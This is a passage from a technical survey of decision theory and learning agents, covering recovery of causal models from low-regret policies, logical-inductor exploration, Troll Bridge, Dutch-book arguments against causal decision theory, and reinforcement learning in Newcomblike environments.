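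For almost all tasks of this kind, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when one variable changes only the spread of another and leaves every expected utility the same.

A made-up example shows how decisions can reveal causal structure. A sailor decides each morning whether to sail. Sailing earns 1 in calm weather and −1 in a storm, and staying in port earns 0. Low air pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings. Storms occur on 20% of all days and 60% of days with a low reading. Suppose the sailor learns that someone has jammed the barometer at "low". If he still reads it as usual, he expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from sailing and stays in port. But a jammed barometer carries no information about the weather, so the expected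 reward from sailing is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and his expected regret from staying in port is 0.6.

Now consider a mixture of two changes. With probability q someone only jams the barometer at "low", and with probability 1 − q a storm is also certain. If r is the chance of a storm when someone only jams the barometer, sailing is worth

q × (1 − 2r) − (1 − q).

For r below one half, a sailor who decides optimally therefore switches from staying to sailing at q = 1/(2(1 − r)). If he switches at q = 0.625, an observer can infer that r = 0.2. If he switches at the same point when the barometer is jammed at "high", the reading does not affect storms. The same test with changes to the air pressure would show that pressure does affect them. The proof finds such switching points for one variable after another, starting with those that directly affect the utility.

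Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider an agent with regret of at most δ after every change. The observer can then recover an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. If the sailor's regret can reach 0.05, he may switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the observer can place r only between 0.16 and 0.24. With a limit of 0.005, the range narrows to 0.196 to 0.204. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may lack arrows whose effects are too weak to detect at this precision.

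Conversely, a causal model with small errors is enough to find policies whose regret is proportional to those errors. The same model also works for any other utility that depends on the same variables, so an agent that copes with enough changes while pursuing one goal has learned what it needs to pursue many others.

Richens and Everitt tested the recovery method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables. It recovered the causal structure much more accurately than guessing would, even from agents with fairly high regret.

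The theorem concerns the information in the agent's policy, which need not take the form of a graph. A table listing the right decision for every possible change would satisfy the theorem, because an observer could reconstruct the graph from it. The theorem doesn't cover the bandit agents of the previous section, whose actions affect the reward by changing other variables. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to such agents, since the assumption that excludes them mainly simplifies the proofs, but they don't prove this.

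### Betting on what an action will do

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results for agents whose actions do change the environment. Nayebi calls them selection theorems because they show which internal structure a set of tasks selects for. They assume a limit on average regret instead of low regret after every change, and they allow the agent to randomize its choices.

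The simplest theorem covers an agent that can see the full state of its environment and can get from any state to any other. In each task, the agent bets on the results of taking a certain action n times in a certain state. Before it starts, it must predict either that at most k of the n attempts will lead to a given next state or that more than k will. It succeeds if its prediction is correct.

Suppose the action leads to that state 70% of the time and n is 10. An agent that bets well claims "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 on, so the point where it switches gives a rough estimate of the transition probability. For n = 100, the switch comes at 70, which gives a more precise estimate. For n = 1, the bets show only whether the probability is above or below one half, so an agent can bet perfectly on single attempts without an accurate model.

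Nayebi bounds the average error of these estimates over all states, actions and next states. If δ is the agent's average regret as a fraction of the best possible success rate, one version of the bound is

1.73/√n + 1.5 × δ,

plus a term of order 1/n. For an average regret of 2%, this gives about 0.20 for n = 100 and 0.05 for n = 10,000.

In large environments, an agent can have low average regret while knowing nothing about what its actions do. With 100 states, the transition probabilities average only 0.01, because they add up to 1 for each state and action. An agent that always claims "at most k" is then wrong in only about 1% of the bets when n is large, so its average regret is at most about 1%. A bound on average regret shows that the agent knows much about the transitions only if the bound is well below one divided by the number of states.

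The recovered probabilities describe the effects of interventions only if choosing an action is at least approximately an intervention. Nayebi also proves that even perfect betting doesn't determine counterfactuals about two actions at once. Suppose each of two actions succeeds half the time. Both might succeed under the same conditions, or each might succeed exactly when the other would fail. The bets are the same in both cases, but the answers to "would the other action have worked?" are opposite.

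When the agent can't see the full state, the theorems concern what it must remember. Suppose two corridors look the same from inside, but walking left leads to an exit 75% of the time in one and 25% of the time in the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the corridors has to bet on the exit with the same probability in both. Whatever the probability, the agent's regret averages at least one third across the two corridors. An agent with lower regret must therefore remember something about how it got there.

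An agent that bets on the exit might put the chance of exit at 60% or at 90%, so simple bets for or against an event don't reveal the event's probability given the agent's memory. Nayebi shows that one can recover this probability by having the agent choose repeatedly between a bet on the event and a lottery whose known chance of success varies from one choice to the next. With K lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). To recover rules for how all these probabilities change over time, he must also assume that they change linearly.

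### Which environments count

The lower bounds on regret from Shahverdikondori and colleagues concern the worst environment with a given number of parents. The agent stays in one environment for all T rounds and can learn there by trial and error, so it doesn't need the robustness that the other two papers require. The agents in those papers have to do well across many tests without practising on each one first.

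| Work | Where low regret is required | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|
| Shahverdikondori and colleagues | In one fixed environment, with time to learn | An action that works there |
| Richens and Everitt | After every local change, without practice | The causes of everything that affects the utility |
| Nayebi | On average over a set of bets | The differences on which those bets depend |

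The theorems therefore don't contradict each other. The sailor can do without causal knowledge as long as nobody touches the barometer, since staying in port after a low reading is then the right choice whatever causes storms. If someone jams it at "low" on one day in a hundred and he doesn't account for that, he loses 0.006 a day on average. A limit on his average regret would therefore require him to learn that the reading doesn't cause storms only if the limit were below 0.006. If the limit applied after each change separately, he would have to learn this for any limit below 0.6.

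How much it helps to know the parent also depends on how long each environment lasts. If V2 and V7 get stuck in the test case and the agent has another 10,000 rounds, it can run UCB again on a new sample of actions, and knowing the parent would save it only the regret from this exploration. If the variables change every few rounds, knowing the parent helps much more because the agent never has time to relearn.

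The agent may also gain some of this knowledge by accident. Of the 37 actions it samples, four or five are optimal on average, and if the parent has a single best value, all of these optimal actions set the parent to that value. An agent that compared its best actions could often guess the parent from what they have in common, even though the algorithm never looks for it. Reward and identification conflict most in environments like the constructed one, where a single best action gives the same result whatever the parents are.

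Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with a smaller set of shifts must still have learned some of the causal structure, but how much it must have learned for a given set is an open question. The theorem does not cover shifts that no intervention on the existing variables can produce, such as the arrival of a new variable.

An agent may need causal knowledge that it can't get from the data it has. Suppose a disease causes a symptom, and a program learns to diagnose the disease from records of both. If a new drug suppresses the symptom without curing anyone, the program should stop treating the absence of the symptom as evidence of health. But the records fit equally well with a causal graph in which the symptom causes the disease, and in that case suppressing the symptom would protect patients. Richens and Everitt point out that no learning method can guarantee low regret in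 both cases unless its training data or further assumptions determine the direction of causation. Records of the symptom alone could determine it if they came from a place where some outside factor had made the disease more common, because the symptom would become more common there only if the disease causes it.

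## Exploration and counterfactuals about the agent's own decision

An agent that knows its own program can reason about it as it reasons about the rest of the world, and may work out what it will do before it does it. This can spoil its comparison of the options. An agent that evaluates actions by conditioning computes, for each action a,

E[U | A = a] = E[U × 1(A = a)] / P(A = a),

where U is its utility, A is the action it takes, and 1(A = a) equals 1 if it takes a and 0 otherwise. If the agent is certain that it won't take a, both parts of the fraction are 0 and the result is undefined. Any value the agent fills in is arbitrary, and a bad value may be the only reason it doesn't take the action.

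### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and its utility is the amount it takes, so it should take the 10. But suppose its program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes bill X, it gets Y dollars" and picks the bill with the highest proven payoff. In formal logic, an "if" statement whose first half is false counts as true. So if the agent takes the 5, the statement "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0 dollars" is true. An agent that proved this statement first would take the 5, which would make the statement true.

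Such a proof can exist even if the agent's logic is free of errors. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" can also prove X. Here X is the claim that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields nothing, and the agent's program guarantees that finding a proof of X would make X true. Researchers call the result a spurious counterfactual.

*Troll Bridge*, an essay on results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a common remedy called the chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. As long as its logic is consistent, the agent can then never prove which action it will take, so it can reason sensibly about all of them.

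Most decisions don't allow proofs about payoffs, so the agent also needs probabilities for statements it can't yet prove. A logical inductor supplies these, including probabilities for what a given program will output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a market. A share in a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and its price is the statement's probability. The prices must prevent any trading strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time from making unlimited profits at limited risk. Such a market learns patterns long before it can prove them, such as giving a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular very late digit of π is a 7. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical.

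An agent can use these prices to choose a bill. In each round it takes the 5 if its expected utility conditional on taking the 5 is higher than conditional on taking the 10, and otherwise it takes the 10. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that this agent may take the 5 forever. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and makes conditional bets that taking the 5 brings 5 and taking the 10 brings nothing. The agent then takes the 5. The bets about the 5 turn out to be accurate, and the market refunds the bets about the 10 because the agent didn't take it. The trader loses nothing and does the same in the next round, so the agent is in a steady state, like the community with its morning ritual.

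In a reply to Garrabrant, Eisenstat pointed out that the inductor can avoid this mistake if its prices are consistent with everything already proved, since the payoffs are easy to prove. The example represents harder problems, in which an agent can't prove what its actions would lead to and has to generalise from experience.

### Defying one's own prediction

Epsilon-exploration gives the agent that experience. Before comparing the bills, the agent checks the market's probability for each of its two actions, taking the 10 and taking the 5. If either probability is below ε, it takes that action. This produces something like randomness in a program that uses no random numbers. With ε = 1%, a trader who pushed the price of "the agent takes the 10" down to 0.5% would lose money, because the agent would then take the 10. The price therefore settles near 1%, and the agent takes the 10 about once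 in a hundred rounds, at times the market can't predict.

In those rounds, the wealthy trader's bet that the 10 brings nothing is finally settled, and the trader loses. Eventually the agent takes the 10 in at least 99% of rounds, and its remaining exploration costs about 5 cents a round. Each round involves a slightly larger version of the agent, which learns from the exploration of earlier, simpler versions. Exploration can therefore inform a decision that each version faces only once.

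The agent can't avoid the remaining loss just by letting ε shrink. Suppose ε is 1/t in round t. A trader can pick out rounds 2, 4, 8, 16, … and keep the price of the neglected action just above 1/t in each. The exploration rule then never triggers in those rounds, and the agent can go on choosing the worse bill in them forever. Because the action never happens, the trader loses what it paid, but at one share per round its losses total only about 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. To prevent this manipulation, the agent has to explore infinitely often in every sequence of rounds that a quick calculation can pick out. It can do so while the overall share of exploration rounds still tends to zero.

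Rare exploration also produces poor estimates. *Musings on Exploration*, an essay critical of the method, points out that the agent divides by the probability of the action, which magnifies any error. An error of 0.01 in the numerator of the formula above becomes an error of 1 if the action's probability is 1%.

### Actions that nobody foresaw

Even with plenty of data, an agent that explores may not learn what would happen if it chose an action deliberately. Garrabrant objects that the agent can take an action either to explore or because the action looks best, and that others may be able to predict only the deliberate choice.

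Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it by predicting its move. Suppose the agent starts out cooperating. When it explores by defecting, the opponent has predicted cooperation and cooperates, so the agent gets 4 instead of 3. The agent learns that defecting gets it more and starts to defect deliberately. The opponent learns to predict this and defects as well. When the agent now explores by cooperating, it gets 0 instead of 1, so it keeps defecting and gets 1 per round instead of the 3 it got at first.

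A variant of the five-and-ten problem isolates the cause. The agent gets the value of the bill it takes plus 100 times the probability that its own market assigned to its taking the 5. With ε = 1%, an agent that normally takes the 10 gets about 10 + 1 = 11, and one that normally takes the 5 gets about 5 + 99 = 104. In both cases, exploration shows that taking the 10 pays 5 more than taking the 5, so the agent learns to take the 10 and ends up with about 11. Its estimate is correct for any single round, because the market probability is fixed before the agent acts. But a single unforeseen action doesn't show what the agent would get if it normally took the other bill.

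This difficulty disappears if the predictor is powerful enough to foresee exploration, because exploratory choices of the 5 then bring the reward. The difficulty is worst in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing time than the predictor. The agent can repeat the predictor's whole calculation and find out whether the opaque box holds the million. Whatever it finds, it gains by taking both boxes. The predictor can't follow the agent's long calculation, but it can learn that agents of this kind take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. When the agent explores by taking only that box, the predictor doesn't foresee this, and the box is still empty. If the transparent box holds 100 dollars, one-boxing therefore earns 0 dollars in the agent's data and two-boxing earns 100.

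### Exploring in the open

*Predictable Exploration* considers an agent that explores according to a rule others can easily predict. The agent itself can then predict which action it will take, so its beliefs conditional on taking any other action become unreliable again. Predictable exploration also fails in the prisoner's dilemma, because an opponent who knows that the agent is about to cooperate may defect, and the agent then learns that cooperating yields a payoff of 0.

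The agent can deal with such opponents by exploring over policies instead of single actions. One policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a slightly higher probability than the agent expects from its opponent. With the payoffs above, an opponent that cooperates with NicerBot instead of defecting gives up 1 but gains about 3, because NicerBot then cooperates too. If the opponent predicts NicerBot and cooperates, the agent learns that the policy works well and also uses it when it isn't exploring. But logical inductor agents that explore unpredictably would still defect against NicerBot, and a shrewd opponent might defect to teach the agent a more generous policy.

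To keep its conditionals meaningful, the agent can use an early state of its market to choose a policy and a later, better-informed state to carry it out. The early market can't predict its own exploration, but others with more computing time can. In Agent Simulates Predictor, exploratory one-boxing therefore earns the million, and the early market learns to one-box. It can also learn to trust the predictor's forecasts, even though the predictor is the stronger reasoner at that stage. An agent that relies on proofs probably can't do the same. It would have to decide early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but late enough to verify that the predictor's proofs are sound, and there may be no time that satisfies both conditions.

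Deciding early means that a less capable reasoner makes the most important choice. If the market runs too briefly, it may choose a foolish policy, and if it runs too long, other agents can't foresee its choice. *Predictable Exploration* gives no rule for how long to run it. A complete policy would also have to specify a response to every possible later state of the market, which is far more than the early market can evaluate, so the agent has to use policies that depend on a few key beliefs.

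Early exploration leaves another difficulty for the later market, whose information includes whether the agent is exploring and therefore rules out some actions. Nisan Stiennon designed a family of test problems around this situation. The agent starts with an accurate prior, which covers its own behaviour, and then observes both the state of the world and whether it is about to explore. It states how much utility it expects from each action. The environment usually carries out the action with the highest stated value, but in a small share ε of rounds it imposes a random one. Stiennon judges the agent by the utility it earns and by the accuracy of its estimate for the action taken.

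An agent that updates on everything it observes knows the state of the world but has to condition on events of probability zero. If it ignored its observation, it could calculate all its conditionals but wouldn't know the state. In Stiennon's solution, the agent keeps what it knows about the state and drops what it knows about whether it will explore. An agent deciding whether to take an umbrella would remember that it is raining but forget that it isn't about to explore, so it could use what it learned by exploring on other rainy days.

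The agent doesn't know in advance which exploration rounds had the same weather. It considers every way of matching them to ordinary rounds and uses the one that gives the highest expected utility. This optimism does little harm, because the agent takes any action it overrates, and the results from ordinary rounds then outweigh the badly matched ones. Stiennon argues that the agent gets as much utility as any agent could in these problems. Outside exploration, its estimate of the utility of the action it takes is off by less than 4√ε times the maximum utility, with probability at least 1 − √ε. For ε = 0.01%, the error is below 4% of the maximum in at least 99% of cases, but for ε = 1% it could be up to 40%.

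All these test problems assume that an action has the same results whether or not the agent takes it to explore.

### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. If it crosses only to explore, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10 instead.

Suppose a simple learning agent starts with an estimate of −1 for crossing and crosses to explore in 1% of rounds. After 10,000 rounds it has about 100 samples, all −10. It never crosses deliberately, so it loses about 0.1 a round by exploring and misses the 10 it would get from a deliberate crossing. More data make its estimate more precise, but the samples only measure the payoff of crossing to explore. If the agent recorded its reason for each crossing, it would notice that it had no data on deliberate crossings. It still couldn't get any by experimenting, because crossing to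 find out counts as exploring.

An agent with a starting estimate of +1 would cross in the first ordinary round, get 10 and keep crossing. *Troll Bridge* therefore attributes the problem in this version to an unlucky prior rather than faulty reasoning. If the troll also destroyed the bridge under anyone without a record of successful crossings, nobody could ever start such a record, and staying off the bridge would be the right decision.

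*Musings on Exploration* calls the problem unfair because one can design a troll for almost any method of exploring. If an agent gives untried actions a bonus, the troll can destroy the bridge whenever the bonus was the reason for crossing. If the agent uses Thompson sampling, the troll can destroy the bridge whenever crossing wasn't the action that looked best overall. Randomised trials are one of the main ways to learn what causes what, and no method should have to perform well in an environment that punishes them. The problem does seem unfair as a criticism of exploration, but recognising this doesn't help an agent in such an environment.

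The problem is more troubling for agents that reason about their own logic. In this version, the agent explores occasionally, follows the chicken rule and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected utility. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses to explore or because its logic is inconsistent. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

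1. Suppose that X has a proof and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent accepts proofs, so it values crossing at −10 and staying at 0. It therefore didn't cross because crossing looked best.
3. It must have crossed to explore or because its logic is inconsistent.
4. In both cases the troll destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

A proof of X would therefore make X true, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove X. It then refuses to cross, even if it thinks its logic is very unlikely to be inconsistent. If destroying the bridge lowered the agent's utility by only 0.000001, it would still give up the 10. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent based on a logical inductor may cross successfully many times, then discover the proof and stop crossing.

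One reader of the essay found this reasoning sensible, because an agent that would cross only if its logic had failed should not cross. The reply compares the agent to a chess player who rejects a move because only a madman would play it. The player has to work out the move's consequences before deciding whether it is mad, but the agent never works out the consequences of crossing.

Researchers disagree about whether every logical inductor has to fail. *passing troll bridge* reports that the original argument looked sketchy and that some inductors might cross the bridge. The idea is to modify the inductor so that it would disbelieve a proof that the bridge will explode. Step 2 then fails, so no such proof turns up. Demski objects in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that this solution depends on the agent being careless about logic. Being more careful would improve the agent's beliefs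 in general but make it fail here.

### A bet against counterfactual beliefs

An agent can also cross if it doesn't calculate its expectations by conditioning. In the broad sense used in this debate, causal decision theory covers any agent that evaluates actions by counterfactual expectations, E[U | do(a)], whatever their source. Such an agent may accept the proof of X and still expect 10 from crossing. But if nothing constrains its counterfactual expectations, they may be no better than the arbitrary values in the five-and-ten problem. Abram Demski has argued that they must equal the conditional expectations, E[U | a].

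Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, considers a repeated game in which an agent picks heads or tails and wins 1 unless its opponent counters the choice. The opponent sees the choice first, so the agent always gets 0. After each round, a causal reasoner concludes that the other choice would have won. It can't predict its own next choice, so it expects 0.5 from either. If it can also decline to play and receive 0.25, it keeps playing forever and gets 0 each round instead of 0.25. Demski proposes that an agent's counterfactual expectations shouldn't be open to this kind of systematic correction by experience. His major caveat is that the principle doesn't constrain beliefs about actions the agent never takes.

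He then turned the complaint into a Dutch book, a set of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The first version, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, uses a problem called Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether the agent will stay in the city or run, and is waiting wherever the agent will go. A causal agent gives itself a 50% chance of escaping, so as part of its choice it will pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if it survives, for an expected gain of 0.5. Once it has acted, it knows that it has met Death and sells the bet back for 0.5, which leaves it with a certain loss of 0.5.

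Demski's revised version offers the first bet before the decision and applies to any action for which the two expectations differ. It needs the following premises:

- Just before deciding, the agent gives the action a positive probability.
- The agent values bets offered before the decision by its ordinary beliefs, and so uses the conditional expectation for the case in which it takes the action.
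- While deciding, it values everything attached to an action by its counterfactual expectations.
- The bets are small enough not to change how likely each action is or what it leads to.
- A rational agent doesn't make a series of trades that it can foresee will lose money whatever happens.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 25% to taking action a, with a counterfactual expectation of 8 for U and a conditional expectation of 2. A bookmaker offers a bet that pays 8 − U if the agent takes a, and nothing otherwise. Beforehand the bet is worth 0.25 × (8 − 2) = 1.5, so the agent buys it for 1. During the decision, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for 0.5. If the agent considers taking a, it expects U to be 8, so the bet looks worthless. If it considers any other action, the bet pays nothing. It therefore prefers to sell in either case, and loses 0.5 whatever it chooses. (The stakes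 are large for clarity and can all be divided by a thousand.) If the conditional expectation is higher than the counterfactual one, the bookmaker reverses the bet.

The bookmaker has no inside information, since it uses only numbers that the agent already has. The agent sells the bet back whichever action it considers, so if it can foresee this, it shouldn't have bought the bet in the first place. This is the reply to the objection that the agent learns which action it is taking when it decides, and may reasonably revise its view of the bet.

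Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a related argument in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. In one of their two scenarios, a causal decision theorist loses money on average from a single choice. The other extends this to a series of choices that guarantees a loss. Philosophers disagree about how much such losses prove when the trades are spread over time. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* notes that an argument of this type also supports the Reflection Principle, roughly the rule that one should already believe what one expects to believe later. It also notes that this rule has compelling counterexamples. For instance, someone who expects to get drunk and then feel sure they can drive safely shouldn't adopt that confidence now.

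The premise that bets don't disturb the decision has also drawn criticism. Suppose an agent prefers the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray scrambled its circuits. It therefore expects disaster conditional on going right, although it believes that choosing to go right would mean a loss of only 10. To exploit this difference, the bookmaker would apparently have to pay the agent to go right. But then going right becomes a sensible choice and no longer indicates damage. In the discussion of *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski replies by making the stakes so small that the agent still goes left and is certain to lose, though only about a millionth of a unit of utility.

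### Actions with no probability

The argument depends mainly on the premise that the agent gives action a positive probability. The bookmaker can take at most P(a) times the difference between the two expectations, a limit of 1.5 in the example. If P(a) were 0.1%, the limit would be 0.006, and at zero the bookmaker would have no bet to sell. A causal agent that is certain it will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem agrees with the conditional expectation for two-boxing, and it can hold any view about one-boxing without risking a loss.

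Exploration can undo the Dutch book, even though it seems to guarantee the premise. Suppose the agent takes a only when exploration forces it to, in 1% of rounds, and otherwise chooses freely. The bet is worth 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 beforehand. The agent buys it for 0.04 and sells it back for 0.02 whenever it chooses freely. In the exploration rounds it can't sell, and the bet pays 6 on average. Overall, the agent gains about 0.04 a round. A defender of the argument can reply that causal decision theory still advises selling with every action, which is bad advice even if exploration sometimes keeps the agent from following it. This reply treats the theory as a standard for judging decisions rather than a description of how the agent works. The argument is more convincing if the agent is uncertain about its action simply because it hasn't finished thinking.

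Before revising the argument, Demski described his doubts about it in *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019). They centre on a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The large box can hold 1,000 dollars, and the small one holds 100. A perfect predictor simulates the agent in front of two full boxes and fills the real large box only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. If the real agent sees a full large box, its probability of taking both boxes is therefore zero, even if it explores.

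A logical inductor can then believe anything about taking both boxes. If a wealthy trader bets that doing so would be a catastrophe, the agent takes only the large box and gets 1,000. If the trader bets that it would be wonderful, the agent is disposed to take both, so it finds the large box empty except in rounds when it will explore by leaving the small one. Neither trader loses its bet, because the agent never takes both boxes when they are full. Demski suggests that the agent consider whether it might be the simulated one. The agent could also run its own program to see what it would do if it saw full boxes, and then observe how the predictor treats agents that act that way. He had no working algorithm that combined these two sources of data.

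He also doubted that the Dutch book supports the conclusion he drew from it. The Dutch book exploits a conflict between the agent's preferences before the decision and its preferences during it. Evidential decision theory also produces such conflicts in other problems. A general objection to them would favour updateless decision theory, in which the agent chooses a complete policy in advance.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski accepts the conclusion of the Dutch book but qualifies it because of Troll Bridge. He argues that the two kinds of expectation should agree in the situations an agent actually meets, but that the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. Suppose both expectations for crossing are 10. In the hypothetical case where X has a proof, the conditional expectation drops to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. If it does, the agent would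 cross for a good reason, the troll would leave the bridge alone, and X would be false. The argument for X therefore fails, so X isn't proved and both expectations remain at 10.

The agent still has to learn counterfactual expectations that should agree with its conditional ones. Demski would rather not force it to explore, because forced exploration would eventually make it press any button that destroys the world. He wants it to experiment when the value of the information seems to outweigh the risk, and expects that any proof of successful learning would have to assume there are no disastrous actions. Even then, experiments may not show the agent whether its counterfactual expectations are right. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the small box holds 1 dollar, and the large box holds 10 if a perfect predictor foresees one-boxing and nothing otherwise. An agent that believes the prediction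 doesn't depend on its choice might try one-boxing, get 10 dollars, and conclude that two-boxing would have brought 11. No later observation can refute this, because that round is over. A trader who bet that two-boxing would have brought only 1 dollar loses money despite being right about what two-boxers get.

With a conditional bet, the market would have refunded the trader's stake. Demski therefore looks for counterfactual bets that the market cancels when the agent doesn't take the action, but whose prices don't automatically follow a proof like the one in Troll Bridge. In ordinary probability theory, a proof that crossing leads to −10 fixes the conditional expectation at −10, so these bets couldn't use the usual definition of conditional probability. He hadn't yet found a way to construct them.

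## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

Like the predictors in the previous section, people who learn what to expect from a machine can foresee some of its choices but not others. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that tests careful and aggressive driving by picking one at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way, and the trial will probably favour careful driving. But if every car of that type then drives carefully, other drivers find out and start cutting in front of them. The trial only measured how well careful driving works when other drivers don't expect it.

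### Rewards that depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, in which these probabilities may also depend on the agent's policy, meaning its probability of taking each action in each state. The environment can respond to the policy in any way, whereas the usual models in game theory assume that the other players choose the best response.

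Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. The transparent box holds 5. If the agent's policy is to take only the opaque box with probability p, that box holds 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. The expected rewards are

one box: 10p

two boxes: 10p + 5

the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing under every policy, but the best policy is to one-box every time.

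Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the future reward from each action in each state and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner one-boxes in 99% of rounds and explores in the rest. It learns that one-boxing earns 9.9 and two-boxing 14.9, so it switches to two-boxing. One-boxing then earns 0.1 and two-boxing 5.1, so it does not switch back. Its estimates are accurate at each stage, but they compare actions under the current policy and don't measure what another policy would earn.

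### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if, in every state, each action it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. The idea comes from philosophy, where some decision theorists hold that a rational choice should still look best to someone who assumes they have made it. In this version of Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy.

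Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. Suppose the learner's policy converges to π and its estimates converge to the true values under π, but π sometimes takes action a in a state where the true value of action b is 0.2 higher. Eventually every estimate is within 0.05 of the true value, and from then on b's estimate is at least 0.1 higher than a's. A learner that gradually stops exploring then takes a with a probability that tends to zero, which contradicts the assumption that π sometimes takes a in that state.

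The proof requires the estimates to become accurate. Bell and colleagues show that they do for Q-learning and two other standard methods if the learner tries every action infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates, and if the environment's response is a continuous function of the policy. A learner that stops trying some actions satisfies only the weaker condition that the actions it still takes all earn the same reward. Any policy that never randomises meets this condition, so a learner that stops trying two-boxing early enough can one-box forever.

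A ratifiable policy can be much worse than the best one. In another of their examples, action a₁ earns 1 and a₂ earns 0, but both lose 100 × (p − ½)², where p is the policy's probability of taking a₁. The best policy sets p to 0.505 and earns about 0.5 a round. Because a₁ always earns 1 more than a₂, the only ratifiable policy is to always take a₁, which earns 1 − 25 = −24 a round.

There may also be several ratifiable policies. Suppose the agent plays with an opponent that draws its action from the same policy, and each gets 2 if both pick a, 1 if both pick b, and nothing otherwise. Always picking a is ratifiable and earns 2. Always picking b, which earns 1, and picking a one third of the time, which earns 2/3 on average, are also ratifiable.

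### Learners that never settle

Every environment that responds continuously to the policy has at least one ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach one. In Death in Damascus, where Death waits in the city he expects the agent to choose, the best policy and the only ratifiable one is to pick each city half the time. An epsilon-exploring learner can't follow this policy because it always favors the city with the higher estimated value. As one city becomes its usual choice, the other starts to look better, and the learner switches.

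A softmax learner can mix actions more evenly. It takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(estimate/temperature) and lowers the temperature over time. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which the agent gets 5 instead of 0 if it meets Death in Aleppo. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which earns about 6.7 on average. In at least 20,000 simulated runs per cooling rate, the learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. Its success rate changed abruptly at the cooling rate where the temperature after n rounds is proportional to 1/√n. They also constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is to choose uniformly at random, and proved that a wide class of learners, including some softmax learners, almost surely never converges on this problem. Near the uniform policy,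 the softmax learner's updates push it further away.

Even the share of rounds in which a learner takes each action may never settle. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Suppose an agent explores in 1% of rounds and estimates each move's value by its average reward so far. It has mostly played rock for 1,000 rounds and has just switched to paper.

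During those 1,000 rounds, the agent tried scissors about five times and lost 50 points. Scissors now beats the opponent's paper, but the agent needs about 50 wins to bring the average score for scissors back to zero. It tries scissors about once every 200 rounds, so this takes about 10,000 rounds. In that time it also tries rock about 50 times and loses about 500 points, so after switching to scissors it needs about 100,000 rounds before rock looks good again. Each phase lasts about ten times as long as the one before. Paper accounts for about 91% of all rounds at the end of its phase and about 9% at the end of the next.

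This calculation ignores chance variation, and Bell and colleagues have only conjectured that the frequencies never converge. In five simulated runs with 1% exploration, the agent kept switching between moves at longer and longer intervals, consistent with the calculation. The instability does little harm here, because an agent that plays nearly the same move all the time mostly draws and so earns close to 0, the best possible average. At the only ratifiable policy, uniform mixing, it would win a third of the rounds, lose a third, and average −3 a round.

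### When repeated play is enough

Other learners do one-box. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't evade prediction by randomising. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary decision process, because the probability of a full box depends only on the action. With their payoffs and 99% accuracy, one-boxing earns an average of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and two-boxing 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.1. A learner that tries both actions repeatedly learns this from its average rewards, without a theory of why the boxes are full or empty. Consistent with this, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that unmodified reinforcement learners learned to choose the action with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma.

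As in the previous section, whether an ordinary learner one-boxes thus depends on whether the predictor foresees its exploratory choices.

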